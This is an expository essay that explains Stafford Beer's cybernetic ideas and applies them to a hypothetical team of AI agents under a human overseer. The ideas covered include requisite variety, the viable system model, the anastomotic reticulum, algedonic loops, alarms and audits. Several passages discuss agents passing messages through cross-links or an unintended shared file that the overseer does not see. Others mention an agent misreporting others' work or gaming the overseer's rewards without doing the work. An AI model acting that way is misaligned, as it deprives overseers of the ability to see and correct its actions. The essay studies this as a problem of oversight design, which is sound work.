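# Stafford Beer's anastomotic reticulum and direct channels between AI agents under oversight

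## Beer's viable system and the oversight of AI agents

An anastomotic reticulum is a network whose branches split and rejoin so often that nobody can work out which way a message came through it. The name comes from Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British operational researcher and consultant who founded management cybernetics, the study of organisations as systems of control. Beer thought working organisations run on networks like this, not on the tree of reporting lines in their organisation charts. His idea bears on artificial intelligence because developers now put language models to work in teams. They have to decide which models may talk to each other directly, while somebody else has to find and correct the team's mistakes.

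In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) traced his thinking back to 1947, when he took charge of an experimental army unit of 180 illiterate young soldiers. He was struck that descriptions of the individual men seemed to fit the unit as a whole. He then spent years in the steel industry, including time as production controller of a steelworks, before becoming a consultant. From 1971 until the 1973 coup, he advised Salvador Allende's government in Chile on running the state's share of the economy.

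In *Brain of the Firm* (1972, with a second edition in 1981 that added five chapters on Chile), Beer asked what the science of control could offer managers. Firms were using computers to do their old paperwork faster, which Beer thought was a waste. He wanted to know what a firm is, given that computers exist, and how information should flow through it. He looked for the rules that a well-run firm shares with the human nervous system, a control system that already worked. Some readers took the resulting model for a long analogy. Beer denied this, and in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he derived the model again from first principles.

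### Variety and Ashby's law

Beer measured a system's complexity by its variety, the number of distinguishable states it can have. He took this measure from Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics. He also adopted Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller can control a situation only if it has at least as much variety as the situation.

Suppose a firm has one chief, three directors and nine division heads, three to each director, and each division is either on plan or off it. The nine divisions together have 2⁹ = 512 possible states. A yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so it takes nine such answers, or nine bits, to find out which state the firm is in. If each director tells the chief only whether the whole branch is on plan, the chief receives three bits and can tell apart 2³ = 8 situations, with one response ready for each. If the same response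 to two different troubles always leaves two different results, eight responses can at best cut the 512 possible results to 512 ÷ 8 = 64, when the chief wanted only one.

Real firms cope because the chief shares control with the directors. Each director oversees a branch of three divisions, which has eight possible states, so eight responses are enough for a branch. Together, the three directors have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of responses, exactly as many as the firm needs. Beer's general rule was that where variety does not match, a manager has to reduce the greater or amplify the lesser. The directors' short reports reduce variety, and delegation amplifies it. But the 512 combinations are enough only while each director can deal with every problem in their branch without affecting another branch, and in most firms that does not stay true for long.

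People told Beer that the law was a tautology. He answered that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong, and asked why, if the law was a truism, managers kept acting as if it were false. His reply is fair, but the law is still rather modest, since a controller with enough responses can pick the wrong one. The number of states also depends on which differences someone chooses to count. Adding a third state for each division, "dangerously off plan", gives the same nine divisions 3⁹ = 19,683 combined states instead of 512.

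Beer gave an everyday version of the same arithmetic, using time. A manager who wants a colleague to know everything about the last hour's work needs another hour to explain it. With ten colleagues, seen two at a time, the explanation takes five hours. A manager who can spare only ten minutes in total has two minutes for each pair, a reduction of thirty to one. Any report in a firm of any size is therefore a drastic summary, and anyone whose job is to catch mistakes depends on what the summary happens to include.

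### The five systems

In Beer's viable system model, an organisation needs five functions, which he called systems, and channels between them to survive. In the firm of thirteen, System One is the nine divisions that do the firm's work, each under its own head. System Two keeps the divisions from disrupting one another, perhaps through a shared timetable, so that a delay in one division changes the plans of the division waiting for its parts. System Three runs the firm day to day. The three directors do this together, sharing out money, people and machines among the divisions and restraining the whole firm when the strain grows too great. System Four deals with the outside world and the future, and combines what it learns with reports from inside the firm. One of the directors might do this as well as running a branch. System Five, here the chief, sets policy and decides what the firm is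 for.

These are functions rather than posts, so in a one-man business the same person performs all five. The model also applies at every scale, because Beer held that any viable system contains viable systems and sits inside another. One director with three divisions is a small firm, and the firm of thirteen may be a single division of some corporation. Anyone who uses the model has to begin by saying which system is under study, because System Five in one diagram is only part of System One in the diagram one level up.

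Beer called the five systems necessary and sufficient for survival, but in the same paper he called the number five arbitrary, because dividing up the work differently might have produced another number. He accepted that nobody can prove a model and said that his should be judged by attempts to falsify it. Yet he also held that a firm that lacks one of the functions and goes on trading is sick and may not survive long. This makes the model hard to falsify, because any apparent counterexample can be called a sick firm. Support for the model comes mostly from what Beer and other users said about its value in diagnosis. It works well as a list of things to look for. For example, a firm with no System Two should have divisions fighting over resources, which an observer can check.

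### What the chart leaves out

Beer called organisation charts "devices for apportioning blame when something goes wrong". A chart accurately records who answers to whom. Its formal reporting lines, the chain of command, form a tree in which exactly one route joins any two members, and when a division fails, one can trace the lines up to the person responsible. Beer objected that people also treat the tree as a picture of how the firm works.

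Beer thought part of the trouble was that the boxes on the chart come from founders' personal preferences. The founder of a small firm does everything that matters and, when the firm grows, first hands over the least enjoyable work. One founder gives away the accounts and another gives away the selling. Later managers treat these choices as principles of organisation. The tree also assumes that all important information can pass through the heads of a few senior people. Beer wrote that a scientist from Mars who studied such charts would conclude that the managing director had a brain weighing half a ton. In the firm of thirteen, 27 of the 36 pairs of division heads are connected on the chart only through the chief.

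Some work also has no place on the organization chart. Production control, the job of fitting delivery dates to the capacity of the machines, belongs to both sales and production. Beer had done the job under each department, and the other was always dissatisfied. He had also seen firms put it under accounting and under engineering. He finally reported straight to the general manager, which made sense in theory but failed because the general manager had no time for it.

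One of Beer's stories shows the gap between doing one's job and getting the work done. A customer ordered a single sheet of metal slightly larger than the works could make, and the sales manager turned the order down. The works manager, furious at this, insisted on taking the order and tried at least a dozen times to fill it. After long delays, senior management investigated and found that the customer meant to cut the sheet into small squares and stamp ashtrays out of them. A car-boot load of offcuts met the need at once. Beer blamed the split between the two managers' departments. A direct line between the two might not have been enough, though, since the works manager did learn of the refusal and still nobody asked what the sheet was for.

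In Beer's account, production held together largely because foremen talked to each other. Where two departments passed the same materials back and forth, their foremen telephoned or met for tea across the road, and one department knew about a held-up batch long before the news could have gone up one branch of the hierarchy and down another. Beer said he had collected scores of examples. In the most striking, one department's productivity fell as stock built up in the department that served it, twenty miles away, and rose as the stock went down. The response came within an eight-hour shift, while a team of scientists needed at least three days to obtain and assess proper measurements. The case is only suggestive, because Beer printed no figures for it and some common cause, such as a change in orders, might have moved both quantities. He added that in a few extreme cases he never discovered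 how the messages travelled, which may worry an auditor.

Beer had also seen firms forbid such contacts because they seemed to undermine the central authority, and he thought this plainly misunderstood how the firms ran. He granted, though, that the chart was never meant to be a model of control. Its old purpose still matters to anyone who has to correct mistakes, because they need to know who should have stopped an error as well as how it spread. The chart doesn't show how it spread, but the foremen's telephone calls don't show who should have stopped it.

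### A team of thirteen agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools and memory that carries out multi-step tasks, such as finding a bug in a program, fixing it and testing the fix. On larger tasks, several agents work together. One of them, the orchestrator, divides the work among the others and collects their results. The overseer is the person or body responsible for detecting and correcting what the agents do wrong, sometimes with the help of monitoring software.

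If an orchestrator has three lead agents, A, B and C, and each lead has three workers, A1 to A3, B1 to B3 and C1 to C3, the team has the same shape as the firm, with thirteen members, twelve reporting lines and one route between any two members. Beer's functions also have rough counterparts in the team. The nine workers are System One, and a shared plan that stops them from overwriting each other's files serves as System Two. The orchestrator and the leads perform System Three when they allocate time and computing power. Somebody has to perform System Four by noticing when the outside world has changed in a way that affects the task, and the team's instructions provide its purpose, which is System Five's role. Beer was writing about people and the computers of 1972, so this mapping extends his model, and none of his evidence came from anything like a team of AI agents.

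The comparison with a firm fails at the top. The chief of a firm is a person who answers for the result, whereas an orchestrator is another agent and can misread the task or misreport what the others did, just as a worker can. The overseer is therefore a fourteenth party outside the tree.

Teams of AI agents also differ from Beer's firms in how direct links arise. Beer warned that when a firm automates a departmental office, the informal ties disappear along with the people, because computers do not take to "shouting to each other across the void" as human beings do. Language models can do this if a developer gives them a channel, and sometimes they can do it through a shared file that nobody intended as one. The direct links in Beer's firms formed without being planned, and managers could tolerate them or try to eliminate them, whereas developers largely decide which links a team of agents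 has. If workers in different branches exchange messages directly, does the overseer learn more or less about what the team is doing?

Suppose the team is moving a company's customer records to a new database. Worker A1 changes the date format while worker B2 is writing the program that reads the dates. If the news follows the chain of command, it goes from A1 to lead A, then to the orchestrator, lead B and finally B2. Any of the three intermediaries may shorten, garble or drop it. A cross-link is a channel between two members who are not each other's direct superior or subordinate. With a cross-link, A1 can tell B2 directly.

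Suppose the overseer reads everything that passes through the orchestrator. Under the chain of command alone, the overseer sees the news about the dates, or at least lead A's version of it. If A1 uses the cross-link instead, the overseer sees nothing unless somebody records that channel. But B2 now has an account of the dates that did not come through lead B. If the two accounts disagree, B2 can report the disagreement upwards, whereas without the link nobody in branch B would have known about it.

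Recording every cross-link does not solve the problem, for the reason Ashby gave. An overseer needs nine bits to record which of the nine workers are on plan. Recording which of the 27 pairs of workers in different branches have exchanged a message takes another 27 bits, not counting the content of the messages.

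## What Beer meant by an anastomotic reticulum

An overseer can at least list the 27 pairs of workers who might be talking across branches. Beer introduced the term "anastomotic reticulum" for networks in which nobody can make such a list. It first appears in an early chapter of *Brain of the Firm*, where he discusses control in general and hardly mentions firms. There it names the part of a control system that connects its inputs to its outputs.

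### From a switch to a river delta

Beer began with the simplest controller he could draw. When a detector registers a disturbance, a switch turns on one of two responses, which move the system away from the disturbance or towards it. The controller tries a little of each and keeps the one that brings the system back to stability. It needs no information about what caused the disturbance. Beer imagined a computer on wheels in a burning building. It has no thermometer, but when its check calculations start coming out wrong, it drives out.

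A manager who takes a phone call, hears two options and picks one is acting as a switch. Beer called such cases trivial. Usually many signals arrive at once through many channels, and many actions follow together. He therefore replaced the switch with a box. The back of the box, the sensory plate, registers everything that comes in, and the front, the motor plate, sends out every instruction. An anastomotic reticulum connects the two plates. "Reticulum" is Latin for a net, and "anastomosis" is the anatomical term for the way blood vessels branch and rejoin.

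The knots in this net are also obscure. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and another founder of cybernetics, estimated that it would take an eighth-order non-linear differential equation to describe how a single nerve cell turns input into output. A business decision may involve a dozen managers, and Beer pointed out that each of them has about ten billion nerve cells.

Beer compared the net to a river delta, where streams keep dividing and running into each other. Someone who lifts a pail of water out of the sea cannot tell which source it came from or which streams it came down. Beer thought it just as hard to say how a group of managers had influenced one another in reaching a decision. An observer who sees the reports go in and the orders come out may be tempted to look for a wiring diagram in between.

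This idea builds on a classification in his first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959). According to Andrew Pickering's history of British cybernetics, *The Cybernetic Brain*, Beer sorted systems into simple, complex and exceedingly complex ones. Electronic computers and planetary systems were merely complex, so science could in principle describe and predict them. He gave only three examples of exceedingly complex systems: the economy, the brain and the company. He did not expect anyone ever to describe the first two fully, and he thought the company was rather like a cross between them. So when Beer wrote that nobody can trace a message through the reticulum, he meant that more work would not make it possible.

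### Routes that are not unique and routes that nobody can trace

In the glossary of *Brain of the Firm*, Beer defined "anastomotic" as branching and reconnecting, and added that "no pathway from A to B is unique". In his comparison with the delta, he also claimed that nobody can find out which pathway a message took. He treated the two claims as interchangeable, but a network can have the first property without the second.

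Suppose the team of thirteen agents has several cross-links, so that worker A1's news about the date format can reach worker B2 by several routes. If every agent records whom each message came from, an investigator can start at B2 and trace the news back from sender to sender to A1, which shows which of the possible routes it took. A hydrologist can do something similar in a real delta by tipping dye into one stream and seeing where it comes out.

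Beer came close to making this distinction. In his chapter on the nervous system, he wrote that nobody can retrace a path through an anastomotic reticulum, because a signal that arrives at one point might have come from any of several others. He concluded that if the system ever needs to look back, it must store records along the route, and that each nerve cell must hold at least its own last state, which implies that routes are untraceable only where there are no records.

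Without records, the source of a message can also be unclear in a tree. If B2 knows only that lead B passed on the news, the news could have started with lead B or with any of the other eleven agents. Only someone who already knows the source can work out the route from the tree.

Beer described decision-makers, whether nerve cells or managers, as adding up many inputs and acting once the total passes a threshold. If B2 receives three warnings and acts after the third, a log shows how each warning arrived but not how much each one mattered. Beer's remark about managers was about this kind of influence as much as about routes. Even a complete log of messages therefore doesn't let an auditor fully trace a decision.

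Beer's inconsistent use of "reticulum" adds to the confusion. In the chapter on control, he kept the English word "network" for systems whose designer can specify the connections, and used "reticulum" for the general case, where this may be impossible. Later he wrote that viable systems have an anastomotic reticulum "rather than a properly designed network", and that its elements form and re-form themselves into suitable structures. His glossary defines a reticulum more loosely, as any network of connections, whether or not anyone can specify unique pathways through it.

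### The thirteen agents as a graph

The first property has an exact form in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by links, though Beer did not put it this way. A link is a single point of failure if cutting it splits the network in two. The two members at the ends of such a link have only one route between them. If the network has no such link, cutting any link on a route between two members leaves another route. So the note in Beer's glossary is true of every pair of members exactly when no link is a single point of failure.

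In the tree of thirteen agents, all twelve links are single points of failure. Cutting the link between A1 and lead A isolates one worker, and cutting the link between lead A and the orchestrator cuts off four agents. Each of the nine workers has only one link, so each needs a cross-link. Four cross-links have only eight ends, so the team needs at least five. Five are enough if they join A1 to B1, A2 to C1, A3 to B3, B2 to C2 and C3 to A1. The team then has seventeen links, and cutting any one leaves all thirteen agents connected. If any one agent fails, even the orchestrator, the other twelve can still reach each other.

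Where the links go matters more than how many there are. A developer who linked the three workers in each branch to one another would add nine cross-links, but each branch would still be connected to the orchestrator by only one link.

The number of independent loops in a connected network is the number of links, minus the number of members, plus one. For the tree this is 12 − 13 + 1 = 0, and with the five cross-links it is 17 − 13 + 1 = 5, because each cross-link closes one new loop. The number of routes grows faster. News from A1 has one route to B2 in the tree and sixteen with the five cross-links, counting only routes that pass through no agent twice. The shortest of the sixteen goes through B1 and lead B.

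An investigator who knows only that the news began with A1 and ended with B2 needs four bits to identify which of the sixteen routes it took. B2 can supply the first bit by reporting whether the message came from lead B or from C2, which leaves eight routes. In the tree, the investigator would not have to ask anything.

All seventeen links can still be drawn easily on a sheet of paper. The team now meets the definition of "anastomotic" in Beer's glossary, but as his chapter on control uses the word, it is an ordinary designed network.

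### Too many possible wirings

Beer then asked how many ways there are to connect the sensory plate to the motor plate. A system with two inputs and two outputs, each either on or off, has four possible input patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11) and the same four possible output patterns. A wiring assigns an output pattern to each input pattern. Each of the four input patterns has four choices, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible wirings.

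The figure of 256 is right, but the table Beer printed to explain it shows a different count. A single output pattern may or may not be connected to each of the four input patterns, which gives sixteen possibilities, and Beer then multiplied sixteen by sixteen. Since there are four output patterns, that method should give 16⁴ = 65,536. The answer is 256 only if each input pattern leads to exactly one output pattern.

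A third input and a third output raise the number of wirings from 256 to 8⁸, or nearly 17 million. In general, n inputs and n outputs have 2ⁿ patterns each, and it takes n × 2ⁿ bits to specify one wiring. For a firm, Beer chose n = 300, which he considered very low, since many companies have more than 300 employees, even without counting machines, products and customers. He put the result at about 3 × 10⁹² bits, but direct calculation gives about 6 × 10⁹².

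To show how large this is, Beer used a limit that Hans Bremermann had derived from quantum mechanics: a gram of matter can process at most 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, however good the technology. Beer imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10²⁷ grams, running for a thousand million years, his figure for the Earth's age. He calculated that it could process about 10⁹² bits, though his own numbers multiply out to about 4 × 10⁹¹. Both totals are too small for the computer to do the calculations for this small firm.

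Beer's rough figures barely affect the argument, because each extra input roughly doubles the work. Using the Earth's actual age, about 4.5 billion years, raises the total to about 1.7 × 10⁹² bits, which is enough for a firm with 298 inputs but not 299.

The figure of n × 2ⁿ bits is the length of a complete list of responses, with a separate entry for every input pattern. Few controllers need such a list. The rule "if a machine stops, call the fitter" covers an enormous number of patterns in a few words. Beer cited a calculation by the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster that shows the difference between a list and a rule. A printed table of the products of all numbers of up to ten digits would make a book 10¹⁵ centimetres thick, and a librarian travelling at the speed of light would need half a day to look up one entry. Yet a child who has learned long multiplication can work out any entry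 with a pencil.

The calculation shows that nobody can examine every wiring and pick the best. Beer concluded that neither people nor firms can find an absolute optimum. He also wrote that there is literally no possibility of analysing a real control system, which is harder to accept, because it would follow only if the system had no regularities for an analyst to use.

Beer added that the anastomotic reticulum is "no good by itself". It could connect any input pattern to any output pattern, and nothing in the net favours a useful connection over a useless one. Something has to reduce the possibilities, even though nobody can prove which way is best. This passage is a difficulty for anyone who cites Beer in favour of letting everybody talk to everybody.

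### The wood-and-brass machine

Beer's remedy was to organise the net a little and leave the rest to the net's own behaviour. He distinguished an algorithm, a full set of instructions for reaching a known goal, from a heuristic, a rule for getting closer to a goal when nobody knows where it is. A walker on a cone-shaped mountain in thick cloud can reach the top by always going up. Similarly, a programmer can instruct a computer to alter its present solution slightly, keep the change if the result is better, and stop when every change makes things worse. The method can fail on a mountain that, unlike Beer's cone, has several peaks, because the walker may stop on a lower one.

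Beer gave an example of how this changes the connections in a net. Suppose one of a computer's inputs is mostly noise. The computer tries giving that input nine-tenths of its former weight. If control improves, it tries eight-tenths, and so on until the input has no weight. Beer warned that the managers would not understand why this had happened and might still believe the input was very important.

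The computer still needs somebody to tell it which results count as better. Beer described a simple machine to show how this could happen. A strip of wood carries two strips of brass, A and B, which do not touch. Ten fixed contacts rest on the brass, five on each strip. A roulette wheel with ten numbers stands for the outside world. Each spin sends current through one contact, lighting a red bulb if the contact rests on A and a green bulb if it rests on B. At the start, red and green are equally likely.

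Then an observer who likes red comes along. Nothing in the machine can represent one colour as better than the other. The observer has no idea how the machine works, but can press two switches, marked "Reward" and "Punish". When the red bulb lights, the observer presses "Reward". The wooden strip slides one notch, a contact that was on B is now on A, and the odds of red become 60:40. If green lights next, the observer presses "Punish". This slides the strip another notch in the same direction, and the odds become 70:30.

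Beer called this arrangement an algedonic loop, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It regulates a system through reward and penalty, without any analysis of how the system works inside. A dog trainer, for example, changes which response follows which command without having to find the nerves involved in the dog's brain.

One push can alter decisions deep inside a net. Beer designed a larger machine with 32 such elements in four rows of eight, in which each row helps to choose the element that acts in the next. Four roulette wheels supply 10,000 possible inputs, and the last row lights one of sixteen bulbs, so each bulb starts with a 0.0625 chance of lighting. The four elements in a column share one piece of wood. If the first column lights green when the observer wanted red, a single hard push on that column raises the chance of its red bulb to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.23,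 and lowers the chance of its green bulb to about 0.025. The first three factors are the chances that the upper rows will steer towards this column, and the observer has changed all three by reacting to one bulb.

Beer thought this machine would be a true anastomotic reticulum if it were a little more elaborate and less precisely designed. He made a cardboard version, which he said worked perfectly but slowly, and T. C. Macnamara Ltd and N. T. Griffin of Exeter University built a full-scale electrical model. The machines show that reward and penalty can steer a net whose operator does not understand it. They are weak evidence about firms, where results may take months to appear and have many causes.

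### Keeping some error

If the observer keeps pressing the switches, all ten contacts of the small machine end up on A, and it lights red every time. Beer compared this to a species that has adapted too closely to its surroundings. If the observer comes to prefer green, the machine no longer produces any green results to reward. So in the version he built, two of the ten contacts bypassed the brass strips, one always lighting red and the other always green. Even when it had fully adapted to red, the machine lit green on one spin in ten. With a hundred contacts, he noted, the rate could have been one in a hundred. Beer complained that managers wasted their firms' errors by treating them only as faults to correct, when an error might also be a sign that the firm needed to change.

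This argument has a gap, because an observer who now prefers green can press "Punish" after each red result. By Beer's own account of the machine, this slides the strip back the other way. Beer replied that the slide would have rusted in by then, so his argument depends on the slide being stuck. His argument is stronger when there are more than two possible responses, because a penalty then shows that a response was wrong without showing what to do instead, and nobody can reward the right response until the system has produced it.

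Beer let the observer push harder when a wrong answer is dangerous, so that the odds might jump from 50:50 to 99:1 in one move. He would not let them reach 100:0, because that would end variation. But someone who oversees the transfer of a company's customer records will want no chance that an agent deletes the only copy. A fixed prohibition is better than an algedonic loop for actions like that.

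### The hierarchy above the net

The observer who likes red is part of what Beer called a metasystem, a system that judges and regulates another in terms the regulated system cannot express. A metasystem may have a metasystem of its own. In Beer's story, a second man receives ten pounds whenever the green bulb lights and pays ten pounds whenever the red one does. He cannot explain this to the observer, who has never heard of money, so he promises to flood the observer's room with red light if green predominates and threatens to take away his bed and board if red does. The observer starts training the machine to light green. Above both men are two philosophers, who arranged all this to find out whether greed would make a man do something pointless.

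Every judge applies a standard that somebody else could judge, so logically the series of judges never ends. Beer accepted that any real organisation has to stop somewhere, and he took survival as the last standard. He also saw that much depends on these standards, because feedback dominates the result and a net that receives the wrong standard will adapt very efficiently to the wrong thing.

Beer had planned some such hierarchy from early on. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, in 1960 he proposed a factory with an artificial brain that would react to its market and evolve without human intervention. People would survey many such production units and decide which to promote and which to hold back, using standards from a level above production.

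A metasystem need not be senior to the system it regulates. Beer's example was a school's timetable, which is a metasystem for the timetable of a single class although it has no authority over anyone. In the team of thirteen agents, the orchestrator is at the top of the chain of command, but it may judge the work by the same standards as the workers and miss the same problems. The overseer is a better candidate for a metasystem, provided they have their own standards.

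The comparison with Beer's machine fails in one respect, though. Strips of brass cannot represent the observer's liking for red, but a language model can read a description of the overseer's standards, discuss them and perhaps guess them from the rewards. It might learn to produce whatever the overseer rewards without doing the work the overseer wanted.

### Whether the term means lateral channels

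In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer called a group of managers with many links between them a "multinode", not an "anastomotic reticulum". The book does give some support to reading "anastomotic reticulum" as his name for cross-links, or lateral channels. Beer admired the foremen who telephoned each other across departments. In a later chapter he redrew a chart of thirteen managers with many extra lines to argue that a group of fallible people can reach reliable decisions, and he maintained that people at the same level of an enterprise communicate far more with each other than seniors do with juniors.

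Beer applied the term "anastomotic reticulum" to the whole complex of activity inside a firm, including the people, materials, machinery and money that turn input into output. The chain of command is as much a part of it as the foremen's telephone calls, so a report that goes up through a director and down again also passes through the reticulum.

Beer's use of the word "lateral" can also mislead. In his account of the spinal cord, the lateral axis carries a signal in at the back and out at the front at the same level, as in the knee-jerk reflex. In a firm, this corresponds to a division handling its own affairs without asking head office, not to one division talking to another.

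Beer's closest example of a reticulum that bypasses a hierarchy was the ascending reticular formation, a tangle of nerve cells in the brain stem. Lower brain centres hold back most incoming signals so that they do not overload the cortex. The formation takes signals from the main pathway and carries urgent ones up past those centres to rouse the higher brain. Beer called this formation an anastomotic reticulum. It bypasses intermediate levels, but it carries signals only upwards and serves the top of the hierarchy.

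Later readers have had little explanation to work from. *The Anastomotic Reticulum (Stafford Beer)*, a 2018 post, is by its own description an incomplete note, published in the hope of attracting a fuller account. Much of it is a passage by Aidan Ward, who had used the viable system model extensively. Ward treats anastomosis as a structure for filtering out nonsense, much as the nervous system separates pain that needs attention from less important signals. This fits the ascending reticular formation, which Beer described as a filter. But as a general account it nearly reverses Beer's view that an unorganised reticulum multiplies possibilities and that organisation has to reduce them.

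Reading the term as cross-links is a similar extension. It keeps the idea that there is more than one possible route, which a developer can build into a team of agents by adding five links. It leaves out Beer's claim that nobody can specify the connections, and often the metasystem too. In Beer's usage, a developer who links A1 to B1 has designed a network. The team comes closer to what he meant if the agents then start leaving each other messages in a shared file that nobody intended as a channel.

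## Kinds of channel that bypass a chain of command

An overseer can read, from the first day, a link that the developer built between agents, but has to discover a shared file that agents have started to use as a channel. Both bypass the orchestrator and would look like the same extra line on a chart. Managers and cyberneticians have described at least six kinds of channel that bypass a chain of command. They differ in five respects: who may open the channel, which way it runs, what it carries, whether anyone can give orders through it, and who keeps a record.

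### Fayol's bridge

Henri Fayol, the director of a French mining company, described one of these channels in 1916. He called the line of superiors from the top of a firm to its lowest rank the scalar chain. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, Fayol thought it was a mistake to leave this chain needlessly, but a worse one to follow it when that harms the business. He proposed that two people in different branches could deal with each other directly, as long as their immediate superiors had approved this and were told at once what the two had decided. Managers now call this arrangement Fayol's bridge.

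In the team of thirteen agents, worker A1's news about the date format takes four messages to reach worker B2 through the chain of command. With a bridge, A1 messages B2 directly, then A1 reports to lead A and B2 reports to lead B. This takes three messages in total, and B2 gets the news in the first. The orchestrator doesn't get the news unless one of the leads passes it on, so an overseer who reads only what goes through the orchestrator would miss even a bridge that follows all of Fayol's rules.

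12manage's *14 Principles of Management* gives a much looser version, in which superiors only have to know that people are communicating across the branches. Lead A might know that A1 and B2 exchange messages every hour and still not know that they have changed the date format.

Fayol also held that in an emergency, an employee who must choose between the chain and the good of the business, and cannot reach a superior for advice, should feel free to do what the general interest requires. He thought employees would dare to do this only if their superiors had set an example. A developer might reasonably accept the bridge but reject the emergency rule, because the rule leaves the agent to judge what the general interest is and whether there is time to ask.

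### Coordination and direct dealings

System Two keeps the divisions of Beer's firm from disrupting one another. In *Diagnosing the System* (1985), Beer gave it the single job of damping oscillation, but it is easy to mistake for a general right to talk across branches. He thought users were more likely to misread System Two and the audit channel than any other part of the model.

Suppose the dates are in a new format but B2's program expects the old one, and both A1 and B2 notice. A1 changes the dates back at the same moment that B2 rewrites the program for the new format. The two still don't match, so both agents change their work again. Each correction is sensible, but they could repeat this forever. A rule in the shared plan that only A1 may change the date format would stop this, whichever format A1 picks.

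Whoever is responsible for both branches has to set up such a rule, usually before the trouble starts. The rule covers only what the workers need to keep out of each other's way. It doesn't determine what B2 works on; Beer drew the lines of command separately. If B2 ignores the rule, somebody in the chain of command has to step in.

He also drew squiggly lines to show operating units dealing with each other directly, as when one department passes half-finished goods to the next. Nobody has to open this channel, because the work can't go on without it. Units can also learn things through it that nobody has reported. The next department learns from a late batch that something has gone wrong upstream, and B2 learns that the dates have changed when its program fails on the new ones.

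In Beer's account, management has six vertical channels for absorbing the variety that the divisions generate. The VSM Test's *Viable System Model* lists them as intervention and regulation, resource allocation, direct links between divisions, links through a shared environment, System Two, and monitoring. Two divisions that sell to the same customers, for example, are linked through their shared environment because their prices affect each other even if the divisions never speak.

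The direct links are on this list because they can reduce what management has to find out. If each of the nine workers uses either the old date format or the new one, there are 512 possible combinations. If A1 and B2 always end up with the same format, 256 remain, and the overseer needs eight bits instead of nine. If all nine workers always matched, there would be only two combinations, and one bit would be enough. So a direct link may save an overseer some work, though it also adds messages to read. The saving is certain only if A1 and B2 always match. If they merely tend to agree, all 512 combinations are still possible, and an overseer who assumes agreement will miss the exceptions.

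### Unofficial contacts

The foremen in Beer's steelworks telephoned each other without anyone's permission. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer insisted that they passed on information and did not give orders. They had neither the knowledge nor the opportunity to change the firm's plans deliberately, but they could react to what was happening. Beer thought managers who treated foremen as smaller versions of themselves would replace this self-regulation with a system of reprimands.

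Beer compared the foremen's contacts to the sympathetic trunks, two chains of nerve tissue that run beside the spinal cord and link the body's local control centres. The VSM Test equates these trunks with System Two. On that reading, a telephone call and an official timetable can do the same job, but they differ in who opened the channel and who can look at it afterwards. A manager sets up the timetable and can read it, while the foremen call each other on their own initiative and usually nobody writes down what they said.

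A list of people's calls to each other would leave out a good deal, including how much each message mattered. Beer noticed that people are skilled at showing how important a message is. They shout, write "urgent" on a note or ask someone not to forget a particular message. He compared this to the way a hormone such as adrenalin changes how strongly the nervous system responds to a signal.

Forbidding unofficial contacts may not get rid of them, either. Beer described a sub-office that replaced its old production control system with a well-designed new one. The foreman used the new system, but some of the charge-hands under him didn't trust it and tried to run their machines from their own little books of private information. Similarly, when surgeons removed part of a sympathetic trunk, signals sometimes still got through because a few nerve cells further along the route relayed them.

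Beer thought the old connections were important, but he held that cutting them would do no harm if the analysts had designed the replacement properly. He worried that the analysts might believe they had cut a connection when they had not. A charge-hand's book is a difficult case for the fifth question because a record exists but only one person can read it.

### Alarms and audits

Beer's algedonic alarm is an urgent signal that something is wrong, which reaches higher management without depending on the levels in between. The best-documented example comes from Project Cybersyn, the system that Beer and his Chilean colleagues designed for running Chile's nationalised industries. According to the historian Eden Medina's *How to Manage a National Economy* (2024), factories sent in daily production figures by telex, a network for exchanging typed messages, and a computer program issued an alert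 whenever a figure fell outside an acceptable range. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* explains that the program was also designed to predict whether an unusual figure was the start of a trend or a passing anomaly.

The project team first sent the alert to the manager of the enterprise concerned. If the manager hadn't solved the problem within a set time, the team sent the alert to the next level up, and so on. Eventually somebody put a label on the wall of the operations room with the name of the enterprise, the abnormal figure and an arrow showing whether it was rising or falling. The label's background was green, yellow or red, depending on how far up the hierarchy the alert had gone.

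So the alert went to the enterprise manager first, but the manager did not get to decide whether to report the problem. A director who sends the chief a short summary through formal reporting lines can leave out a bad week, but in Cybersyn a deadline decided when the news went up. This arrangement gives the people closest to a problem a chance to fix it, but it delays the alert to those above them. If lead A and the orchestrator each had ten minutes to deal with an alert about worker A1, the overseer would hear about it after twenty. That delay is acceptable for a slow program but not for an agent that is deleting customer records.

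An alarm carries very little information and doesn't explain the cause of a problem. If it identifies one of the nine workers and shows whether some measure is too high or too low, there are 18 possible messages, which is just over four bits. Alarms are also only as reliable as the ranges someone has set for the measures. By October 1972 about 60 per cent of the enterprises in Chile's state-run industry were in the system, but according to Beer, many of their measures had not yet been properly calibrated.

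Beer later sketched a similar alarm for food supplies. A local committee would report how much meat it had, how much the rationing rules allowed it and how much it would like. If the amounts were 40, 50 and 100 kilograms, the first divided by the second would be 0.8, and the second divided by the third would be 0.5. A drop in the first ratio would warn the distribution system of a coming shortage. A drop in the second would warn the planners, who might have to arrange more imports.

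Beer also wanted to let the public raise an alarm. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes Beer's plan to put meters in a representative sample of Chilean homes, so that people could register pleasure or displeasure while watching a political speech on television. The government or the studio would see the result immediately. A household could use this channel without going through a party or a ministry, but couldn't use it to explain what it disliked.

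An audit works in the opposite direction from an alarm. In *Diagnosing the System*, Beer called the audit channel System Three Star and described it as a sporadic, high-variety intervention in actual operations. The auditor examines the work itself in detail, not the summary the unit's head sends up. Nobody has time to do this continuously because, as Beer noted, a manager would need an hour to explain an hour's work, but an audit can find problems that no alarm detects.

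Its weakness is that it can miss what happens between visits. Suppose an auditor picks one of the nine workers at random each day and reads everything that worker did. After nine days, the chance that the auditor has never picked A1 is still (8/9)⁹, or about 35 per cent.

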